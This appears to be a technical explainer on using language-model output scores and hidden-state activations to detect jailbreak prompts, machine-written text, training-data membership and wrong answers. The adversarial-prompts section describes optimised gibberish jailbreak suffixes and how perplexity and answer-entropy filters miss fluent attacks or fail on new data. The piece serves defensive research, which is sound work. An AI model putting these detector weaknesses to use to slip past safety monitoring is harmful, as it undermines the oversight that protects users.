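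Some online services return only a chat model's most probable tokens. In that case, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the missing probability to one extra token labelled "other" before computing entropy, and predicts that the result will be slightly too low. But the error can be large. At the position with 400 names, applying this method to the top 100 tokens would give 1.35 nats instead of 3.07.

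The simplest remedy is to score text with the base model, if the developer has released it. If both models are available, one can also compute the ratio of the likelihoods they assign to a text. But a chat model's tuning data covers many subjects, so a text with a higher likelihood under the chat model may just be written like a chatbot's answer.

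## Uses: adversarial prompts, machine-written text, training data and wrong answers

Whether a high or a low score is suspicious depends on the task. Gibberish that an attacker's software adds to a prompt has high surprisal, while text that a model wrote or memorised has low surprisal. Some detectors score text that somebody supplies, and others score the model's answer.

| Task | What the detector scores | Whose probabilities | Usual warning sign |
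|---|---|---|---|
| Finding machine-optimised attack prompts | The prompt | Any language model's | High surprisal |
| Finding attacks that succeed | The start of the answer | The attacked model's | High surprisal |
| Finding machine-written text | The text | The suspected author's, or a stand-in's | Low surprisal |
| Finding training data | The text | Those of the model that may have trained on it | Low surprisal |
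| Finding wrong answers | The answer | Those of the model that wrote it | High surprisal or entropy |

### Adversarial prompts

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway. Some jailbreaks contain a string of tokens that an automated search found by trial and error. The search does not aim for readable text, so the string usually looks like gibberish. If a request has 30 tokens with a mean surprisal of 3 nats, adding a string of 20 tokens at 10 nats each raises the prompt's perplexity from 20 to 330.

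Two papers from 2023 tested filters based on this difference. Alon and Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that prompts containing optimised strings had very high perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity alone flagged too many ordinary prompts, so they trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which caught most of the attacks in their test set. Jain and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared a perplexity filter with other simple defences.

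A harmful request in fluent prose can be as predictable as a harmless one, so a perplexity filter can miss it. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) score the model's answer instead of the prompt. They expect a safety-trained model to be confident when it refuses a request or answers a harmless one, and less confident when a jailbreak has made it answer something it was trained to refuse.

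Their detector, SENTRY, takes the first ten tokens of the answer and computes a weighted mean of their surprisals:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,(-\ln p_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger when removing token $i$ changes the meaning of its sentence more, as measured by word vectors. The researchers call the score predictive entropy, but it uses only the probability of each token the model wrote. Because they use greedy decoding, the score is a weighted mean of $-\ln \text{MSP}$.

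Each model was tested on 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. For Llama 3 8B, the typical scores (the mean of the middle half) were 0.15, 0.12 and 0.44. Scoring 250 tokens instead of ten gave almost the same separation. The threshold was the 75th percentile of the harmless prompts' scores, so the detector flags a quarter of those prompts by design. With Llama 3 8B, the detector caught every successful jailbreak, with a precision of 0.72.

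| Model | SENTRY (F1) | Unweighted mean surprisal (F1) | Llama Guard (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise harmful text, is at a disadvantage in the comparison because it was also given only ten tokens. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs far more text. The weighting helped a lot with Mistral, made no difference with Llama 2 and hurt with Vicuna.

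The results for Vicuna also show that the method depends on safety training. Vicuna answered most of the openly harmful prompts even without a jailbreak, and its typical score was lower for jailbreaks (0.16) than for harmless prompts (0.19). If a model rarely refuses, there is no reason to expect unusual uncertainty when it complies.

A bigger concern is that, for any one model, all 50 jailbreaks used the same wrapper around different requests. For a version of Llama 3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the upper and lower quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, which suggests that the model began nearly every answer in the same way. The detector may therefore have learned little more than how each model responds to one wrapper. A second test used 200 prompts of each type but reused the wrappers. F1 for jailbreaks was about 0.8 for five of the seven models, 0.59 for Vicuna and 0.35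 for Falcon3, which had refused every jailbreak in the first test.

### Machine-written text and training data

Language models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text tends to have low surprisal. Training also raises the probability a model assigns to the texts in its training data. Surprisal can therefore help detect whether a model wrote a text and whether the text was in its training data. The second task is called membership inference.

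Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best possible score is the same for both:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x)}{P_{\text{human}}(x)}$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the probability of the text in human writing generally. For machine-written text, this follows from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If a text came from one of two known distributions, no test catches more cases at a given false-alarm rate than the ratio of the two probabilities.

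For membership, the proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity that matches its training data exactly. If $k$ of the $N$ training texts are copies of $x$, the model gives $x$ a probability of $k/N$. Without deliberate inclusion, the number of copies follows a binomial distribution with mean $N P_{\text{human}}(x)$. If somebody includes one copy deliberately, only the other $N-1$ texts are random. Dividing the probability of $k$ copies in the second case by that in the first gives

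$$\frac{k}{N\,P_{\text{human}}(x)} = \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x)}{P_{\text{human}}(x)}$$

If a private letter would turn up 0.001 times on average, finding one copy gives a ratio of found to expected copies of 1,000. If a licence notice would turn up 100 times on average, finding 101 copies gives a ratio of 1.01, which is almost no evidence. A test based only on low surprisal would rate the notice as more suspicious than the letter.

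Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, so practical methods approximate it, for example with a second language model or altered versions of the text. Koike and colleagues ranked 15 methods on both tasks and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two rankings. Binoculars, designed to detect machine-written text, had the best average on both tasks. Their theorem does not guarantee such a correlation, and real models usually see most of their training texts only once.

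In practice, membership is much harder to detect. The researchers tested Pythia models, using texts from the models' training data as members and texts from the matching test set as non-members. For the largest model (12 billion parameters), the AUROC averaged over five kinds of text was 0.551 for surprisal and 0.530 for entropy. For the smallest, both were 0.515. Even the best method on Wikipedia articles reached only 0.629.

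Surprisal had a higher AUROC on computer code, 0.836 with the largest model, probably because the training files were easier to predict and not because the model had memorised them. When the researchers subtracted the surprisal under a much smaller Pythia model, the AUROC fell to 0.436. If the large model had memorised its training files, its advantage over the small model should have been greatest on those files.

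Machine-written text is much easier to detect when the model that wrote it also scores it. On news articles, the AUROC of surprisal was 0.946 for GPT-2 XL and at least 0.999 for two chat models. Entropy also worked well for the chat models (0.923 and 0.999), but its AUROC for GPT-2 XL was only 0.389, which means that GPT-2 XL's articles tended to have higher entropy than the human ones.

Surprisal and entropy can disagree in this way because a model's own samples have surprisal close to their entropy, while human text often has higher surprisal than entropy. Suppose the machine-written articles average 2.6 nats on both measures, and the human ones average 3.0 nats of surprisal and 2.4 of entropy. Low surprisal would then indicate machine-written text, and low entropy would indicate human text. The difference from the chat models is consistent with the finding by Cao, Valiant and Liang that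 instruction tuning lowers entropy.

Usually, though, nobody knows which model wrote a text, or the text comes from a commercial model whose full probabilities are unavailable. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) tested this harder case by scoring text from 17 models with a different one, GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021. The 17 models wrote new text from the first 30 tokens of a human text, polished a human text or rewrote one. Nearly all texts had between 90 and 220 words, which limits the effect of length. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of machine-written texts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

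| Detector | New text | Polished text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (low surprisal) | 0.494 (1%) | 0.465 (2%) | 0.434 (1%) |
| Entropy | 0.652 (11%) | 0.554 (10%) | 0.581 (12%) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.777 (43%) | 0.572 (12%) | 0.546 (10%) |
| ImBD | 0.860 (41%) | 0.789 (27%) | 0.783 (29%) |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.953 (78%) | 0.930 (78%) | 0.923 (78%) |

Flagging texts at random would catch 5%, so likelihood did worse than chance. The other models' writing is evidently not especially predictable to GPT-Neo. Polished and rewritten texts are also harder to detect because they keep much of the human original.

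Fast-DetectGPT divides excess surprise by its standard deviation and reverses the sign, so high values indicate machine-written text. It does well on new text but barely beats guessing on the other two kinds. DetectAnyLLM uses the same quantity but retrains the scoring model on pairs of human and machine-written texts, pushing the value towards 0 for human text and 100 for machine-written text. The retrained model no longer has to predict text well, so this method is closer to a trained classifier than to a typical output score. The scoring model's recency seems to matter more than its size. On rewritten text, a retrained Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.891 for the older GPT-J with 6 billion.

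The direction can also depend on the kind of text. On stories polished by GPT-4o, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.808 and entropy had one of 0.280, but on polished news the figures were 0.440 and 0.612. These results are consistent if the test treated high entropy as a sign of machine-written text. The polished stories would then be easier for GPT-Neo to predict than the originals, and the polished news slightly harder.

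*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) detects machine-written text without assuming in advance that its perplexity will be higher or lower than that of human text. The method shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and computes the text's perplexity before and after. In the paper's examples, perplexity varied less among machine-written texts than among human ones before shuffling, and more afterwards. The detector compares the sum, difference and ratio of the two perplexities with distributions fitted to known human and machine-written texts from the same domain. It can leave a text unclassified if it fits neither distribution.

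### Wrong answers

A language model's false statements are often called hallucinations. Detectors based on output scores flag answers with high surprisal or entropy, on the assumption that a model's predictions are less certain when the answer is made up.

Entropy may be high at only one token of a wrong answer, such as the year of a treaty. This is a reason to combine the mean entropy with the maximum, as Villani and colleagues do. They tested their combined score on ten models and eight question-answering datasets. The token entropies of wrong and right answers typically differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. When the researchers removed the difference in means, the shapes of the distributions still differed significantly in all 80 experiments, so the mean doesn't capture every difference between wrong and right answers.

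Perplexity doesn't seem to miss much that helps with detection. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, its AUROC ranged from 0.574 to 0.781. The combined score's AUROC was at most 0.021 higher, and on some datasets it was lower. Even these small gains may be overstated, because Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score.

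Answer length can make an entropy score appear to detect wrong answers when it only reflects length. Suppose that every token's entropy comes from the same distribution, but right answers have 5 tokens and wrong ones have 15. When one right answer is compared with one wrong answer, the largest of the 20 entropies is equally likely to be at any position, so it falls in the wrong answer 15 times out of 20. Scoring answers by their maximum entropy therefore gives an AUROC of 0.75. The sum of the entropies has the same problem, but the mean largely avoids it.

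Researchers should therefore test length as a separate baseline. In the experiments by Villani and colleagues, the combined score beat length 85% of the time, more often than it beat any other rival. Length was a fairly weak baseline there, but it still matched or beat the combined score in the other 15%. Models also differ in whether jailbreaks get longer or shorter answers than openly harmful requests. In preliminary tests for SENTRY, Llama 3 8B's median answer had 230 tokens for jailbreaks and about 28 for openly harmful requests, which it refused. Mistral 7B gave shorter answers to the jailbreaks. SENTRY removes the influence of length by scoring exactly ten tokens.

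*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, testing every detector on the same answers. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows AUROCs averaged over two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The entropy score uses the probabilities of five sampled answers, so it takes more compute than perplexity. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the hidden states of labelled answers from the same dataset.

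| Task | Perplexity | Perplexity, lowest and highest model | Entropy from five answers | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.69 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Summarising | 0.58 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.59 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Writing code | 0.61 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
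| Using software tools | 0.77 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Perplexity is a respectable baseline for most of these tasks, but it is close to guessing on some combinations of task and model. Entropy computed from five answers beats perplexity by the widest margin in science, but it does worse than perplexity on five of the eight tasks. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and entropy have the same AUROC, to two decimal places of a percentage point, on four tasks. Scores computed from different answers are unlikely to match so closely, so those entries may contain an error.

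Perplexity works least well on summaries, probably because uncertainty about the wording is weak evidence of whether the facts are right. A tool call has a strict format with few acceptable alternatives, so uncertainty there is more likely to concern the content.

Neither score detects falsehoods that a model states confidently. If the training data repeat a popular misconception, a model can learn it as firmly as a fact and state it with the same low entropy. Villani and colleagues point out that no test based on entropy can work if right and wrong answers have the same entropy distribution. A mistake can also make the text after it easy to predict. For example, after writing the wrong year for a treaty, a model may confidently add details that fit that year, with uncertainty visible only at the first wrong token.

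### Choosing the direction, aggregation and threshold

Researchers have to decide before the test whether high or low scores will flag a text, because a detector in use has no labels to show when to reverse a score. Even reliably low surprisal could mean either that the text is machine-written or that it was in the model's training data. Koike and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which membership tests often mistook machine-written text for training data.

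Averaging only the most surprising tokens works well for detecting machine-written text. Min-K%, set to use the least probable fifth of tokens, raised the AUROC for GPT-2 XL's news articles from 0.946 to 0.994 and for its poetry from 0.968 to 0.993. This is probably because people occasionally choose words to which the model assigns very low probability, while the model seldom does. The same method hardly helped detect whether text was in the training data, raising the 12-billion-parameter model's average AUROC only from 0.551 to 0.558.

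An adjustment can also help on one task and hurt on another. One method divides a text's surprisal by its compressed size to account for simple or repetitive text. It ranked 10th of the 15 methods at detecting whether a text was in the training data, but 14th at detecting machine-written text. Machine-written text compresses better than human text, so dividing by compressed size removes part of the difference in surprisal used to tell them apart.

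A detector with a higher AUROC can still catch fewer machine-written texts at a usable threshold. In tests by Fu and colleagues, ImBD had a clearly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT on new text (0.860 versus 0.777), but it caught slightly fewer machine-written texts at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. SENTRY's threshold for Llama 3 8B was 0.21, based on 50 harmless prompts. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored about 2,000 other harmless prompts, the typical score was 0.24, so the old threshold would probably flag more than half of them. Raising the threshold to 0.34, the 75th percentile of the new scores, would bring false alarms back to a quarter of these prompts, but it would miss at least a quarter of the jailbreaks, whose lower quartile was 0.33.

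Even the original results would look much worse at a realistic base rate. A third of the test prompts were jailbreaks, and the detector caught all of them with a precision of 0.72, so it must have flagged about 19% of the other prompts. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, only about 5% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

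## Why output scores are flat lines on a plot by layer

Papers that compare activation scores with output scores often plot detection AUROC against the model's layers. The activation score appears as a curve, which may rise and fall, while entropy and one minus MSP appear as horizontal lines. The lines are horizontal because the model computes its next-token probabilities once, after the last layer, so each output score has a single AUROC that is plotted at every layer. This would be true whatever the model had learned, so the flat lines are not evidence that the middle layers hold something the output lacks.

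Here is an invented example with three ordinary texts and three unusual ones. The activation score measures how far a text's hidden state is from those of ordinary reference texts at the same layer.

| Text (invented data) | Distance, layer 3 | Distance, layer 6 | Distance, layer 9 | Distance, layer 12 | Entropy | 1 − MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 52 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
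| Ordinary 2 | 15 | 24 | 33 | 60 | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary 3 | 12 | 22 | 35 | 71 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Unusual 1 | 11 | 23 | 38 | 61 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Unusual 2 | 13 | 29 | 41 | 66 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| Unusual 3 | 14 | 31 | 47 | 75 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The distance has one AUROC for each of the four layers, and these form a curve that peaks at layer 9. Entropy is computed from the model's output, so it has only one AUROC, which the plot shows as a flat line at 0.67. The distances grow with depth even for ordinary texts, but this doesn't affect the curve because each AUROC compares texts only at the same layer.

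The height of the entropy line depends on the model, the texts, the temperature and the rule for combining token scores, but not on the layer. Entropy can vary by layer only if each layer has its own next-token distribution. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) obtains these distributions by applying the unembedding matrix to intermediate hidden states.

### Why activation scores can change with depth

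Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) published a typical set of activation curves in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*. They computed Mahalanobis distance and two other activation scores at each of the 12 layers of a text classifier trained on film-review sentences. The AUROCs varied a lot between layers, and the last layer was rarely the best.

One reason for this variation is that each layer adds something to the hidden state, so the score is computed from a different vector at each layer. Researchers also refit the reference statistics at each layer. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean of the reference vectors and their covariance, which describes how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that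 the covariances of two layers tend to differ more the further apart the layers are, and that the last layer's covariance often differs sharply from those of earlier layers. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on.

If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at layer 5 and 20 at layer 25, a deviation of 10 is extreme at layer 5 but unremarkable at layer 25. A detector fitted at layer 5 would therefore raise constant false alarms at layer 25. Each point on the activation score's curve is a separate detector, fitted to reference text at its own layer. This gives the activation score an advantage unrelated to depth, because raw entropy uses no reference text.

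What the layers do also changes with depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions and made their entropy very high, but the models coped well with changes to the middle layers. From this and other measurements, the researchers propose four overlapping stages:

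- The earliest layers stay close to the identity of each token and combine it with its neighbours, for example joining the pieces of a word or name. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
- The layers up to about the middle build features from the wider context. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states improve a lot at this stage, although the states are hardly any closer to the final prediction.
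- After the midpoint, the layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
- The last layers sharpen the prediction, partly by removing features that are no longer useful.

This is a hypothesis about averages, and individual tokens may behave differently. It could explain why a score for unfamiliar subject matter might work best in the middle layers, where the hidden state describes the context and is not yet mainly a prediction of the next token. The last layer also differs in its outlier dimensions, which tend to favour common words. Macocco and colleagues found that most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

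Some measured curves peak in the middle layers, and others are nearly flat. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports that one detector of false answers did best at blocks 16–18 of Qwen2.5-7B. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two detectors of harmful requests stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onward in three of four model families. Unlike the flat line of an output score, the flatness of these curves is a real finding, because every point is a separate measurement.

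A jump or drop at the very end of a curve may come from the software. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out that the last hidden state in the usual list for GPT-2 has already passed through the final normalization, while the earlier ones have not. It also examined an older plot for another model, T5, in which readability seemed to collapse just before the output. Applying the missing normalization to the state before the output improved text recovery from that state by 38 percentage points. The old plot had also shown the final output twice.

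### What normalization removes

Nearly all current models normalize the last hidden state before computing the logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, give the formula for the common version, RMSNorm, for a hidden state $h$ with $d$ coordinates:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For the hidden state (3, 4), the denominator is about 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13). For (6, 8), the denominator is about 7.07, and with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001 the result differs from the first by less than one part in a million. Doubling a hidden state therefore leaves the probabilities and every output score practically unchanged.

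An activation score computed before normalization can distinguish hidden states that differ only in length. If ordinary hidden states have an average length of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a state of length 200 is ten standard deviations from the average. Normalization removes this difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final vectors all have a length of around 140, according to *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025). GPT-2 and Pythia instead use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate also has no effect on the output.

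Adding length to the hidden state in only some directions can still change the logits. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding matrix ignores the third coordinate. If a neuron adds 12 to that coordinate, the length rises from 5 to 13. After normalization, the first two coordinates are 5/13 of what they would have been without the neuron, and the logits shrink by the same factor. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 would become 1.15, 0.77 and 0, which raises the entropy from 0.71 to 1.00 nats without changing the order of the tokens.

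Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way. Of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's hidden state, the unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen. Certain neurons in the last layer write almost only to these directions. When the researchers held the normalization scale fixed, the neurons had much less effect on the loss. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reported that disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, disabling them changed neither.

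### What the unembedding matrix barely reads

A direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero has no direct effect on the logits, but directions it amplifies only weakly can still matter for prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least and replaced the hidden state's component along them with its average. In all ten models tested, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, yet on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

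This happens because the most probable tokens differ from each other along these directions. Suppose that "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the split to 73% and 27%. The same change to two tokens with almost no probability has almost no effect. Individual documents vary a lot around Xu's averages, though. Depending on the model, the change in prediction exceeded that from random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents.

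*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector of wrong answers on the same kind of weakly read directions. The detector used only 5% of the directions and had an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The paper describes these directions as a "reasoning" part of the hidden state that has minimal influence on the output. The result is good evidence that the directions are useful for detection, but they do affect the output. When Xu removed them from Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable token changed more often than with random removals of the same length.

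### From a distribution to one number

The softmax discards any amount added equally to all logits, but little else. Finlayson and colleagues show that someone who has the full list of log-probabilities and the model's output weights can calculate the normalized hidden state. The list for Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 entries, but they all come from a vector of 4,096 numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property to compress next-token distributions without loss. In practice, rounding could make it hard to recover the directions in the hidden state that affect the logits least.

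Most of the loss therefore occurs when a detector reduces the distribution to its entropy or its largest probability. An invented model with two coordinates and four possible tokens shows how large the loss can be. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 2) for "noon", (−1, 2) for "six", (1, −2) for "gneiss" and (−1, −2) for "schist". The ordinary texts are ferry timetables, and the two coordinates of their final hidden states are uncorrelated. The first has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

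| Final hidden state | "noon" | "six" | "gneiss" | "schist" | Entropy | 1 − MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| (1, −3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 12.0 |

Entropy and MSP depend only on the sizes of the probabilities, so they can't distinguish a confident prediction about ferry times from an equally confident one about rocks. Mahalanobis distance can distinguish them because the second coordinate is 12 standard deviations from its usual value. The two states have the same length, so normalization doesn't explain the difference.

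The full output distribution would have revealed the rocks too, since a model reading a timetable rarely gives "gneiss" a probability of 0.88. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the log-probabilities, with a mean and covariance fitted to ordinary text, would still be an output score. Apart from rounding, the log-probabilities contain all the information in the normalized final state. A large gap between the curve and the entropy line may therefore come from using thousands of numbers for the curve and only one for the line.

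### What a single hidden state determines

It might seem that hidden states must always be at least as informative as the output, because the model computes the output from them. This holds for the last layer but needs care elsewhere. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and let $L$ be the last layer. The next-token distribution is

$$p_t = f(h_{L,t}), \qquad\text{where}\qquad h_{L,t} = g_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, h_{\ell,2}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

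The function $f$ covers normalization, unembedding and softmax, and $g_\ell$ covers the layers after $\ell$. Entropy and MSP at position $t$ depend only on $h_{L,t}$. The best possible detector that uses $h_{L,t}$ does at least as well as either score, since it could calculate that score from $h_{L,t}$. Surprisal is different because it also depends on the actual next token, which is not an input to $h_{L,t}$.

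Activation scores can do worse than output scores because the ones used in practice are not the best possible detectors. When Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on posts from the forum 4chan, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.35, compared with 0.65 for perplexity.

The vector $h_{L,t}$ depends on a middle layer's hidden states at all positions up to $t$. In "The ferry leaves at", a later layer may use attention to bring information from "ferry" to "at". Keeping the middle-layer vector at "at" but replacing the earlier vectors with those from another sentence could therefore change the prediction. The model computes its output from the middle-layer vectors at all positions up to that point, and no single one determines it. The entropy at "at" may reflect information that reached this position only after the layer being scored.

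A single vector may, however, contain enough information to identify the whole prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They also compared the vectors from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical at any layer they tested. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work out the prompt from the vector and then run the model to get the output. The model's later layers don't do this, so the statement about its own computation still holds.

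Vectors can also be different without being easy to tell apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. A distance score could easily miss the smallest of these differences. If the vectors identify the prompt at every layer, then a curve that rises and falls shows how easily one score can use information about the text at each layer, not whether that information is present.

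### Reading the gap between the curve and the line

Where the curve lies above the entropy line, the activation score at that layer separated the texts better than output entropy did. If the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results, the gap may be smaller on new texts. Even if the gap also appears on new texts, the output may still contain the relevant information, and another output score might do better than entropy.

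*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared ways to detect wrong answers to medical questions. A linear classifier trained on hidden states had an AUROC 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy. A plot with only an entropy line would make the hidden states look far better than the output. But the paper also tested a second output score, the probability each model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The classifier beat this score by 0.04 to 0.05 on two smaller models, and by at most 0.01 on two larger ones.

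The ranking of detectors can also depend on the measure. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares detectors that predict which families of physics questions expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. A classifier on the hidden states at layer 18 had the lowest Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. But when thresholds were set to flag 10% of the stable families, this classifier missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones, while a classifier based on token entropy missed 64.3%.

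Researchers can test whether hidden states add anything beyond the output by combining several output scores and measuring the improvement when hidden states are included. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for wrong answers in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on free-form answers and about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

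## Predictions and entropy read from intermediate layers

Researchers can compute a next-token distribution at each layer by passing that layer's hidden state directly to the part of the model that produces the output. Entropy then has a separate AUROC at each layer. Entropy computed this way is, strictly speaking, an activation score, because it depends on a hidden state that the model has not finished processing.

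### The logit lens

The simplest way to do this is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as if it were the last one:

$$n_\ell = \text{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad z_\ell = W_U\, n_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}(z_\ell), \qquad H_\ell = -\sum_i p_{\ell,i} \ln p_{\ell,i}$$

Norm is the model's own final normalization and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix, so the lens needs no training. In the invented model from earlier, $W_U$ has the rows (1, 2) for "noon", (−1, 2) for "six", (1, −2) for "gneiss" and (−1, −2) for "schist". If the hidden state in a middle layer is (4, 1), RMSNorm turns it into (1.37, 0.34). The logits are then 2.06, −0.69, 0.69 and −2.06, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.05, 0.19 and 0.01, and the entropy is 0.73 nats. If the later layers change the state to (3, 4), the entropy falls to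 0.49 nats and "six" replaces "gneiss" as the second most likely token.

The final hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets all those additions to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that this is a bad guess if the additions are far from zero on average. To measure the bias, they averaged the probability of each vocabulary entry over many positions, once for the lens and once for the model's output, and computed the divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits (about 3 nats) at most layers. For comparison, the same divergence between the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was 0.0068 bits.

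In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model will output or what information it uses internally.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues added a trained correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

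$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector substitutes a constant for what the later layers would have added, and the matrix accounts for layers that represent the same feature in different directions. Training starts with no correction and minimises the divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. It doesn't use the correct next token, so the lens is trained to match the model's final prediction rather than improve on it.

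*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares how often the top token of each lens was the real next token, over 204,800 tokens and a model with 12 layers:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The choice of lens changes accuracy threefold at layer 0 but makes no difference at the last layer. Many studies use the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues released in 2023. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026), the 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes these lenses as severely undertrained and reports much lower divergence with a different training method.

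### When predictions form

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to four models on Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, final predictions that were determiners, such as "the", first ranked top around layer 5, while those that were nouns, verbs or adjectives did not rank top until nearly layer 20.

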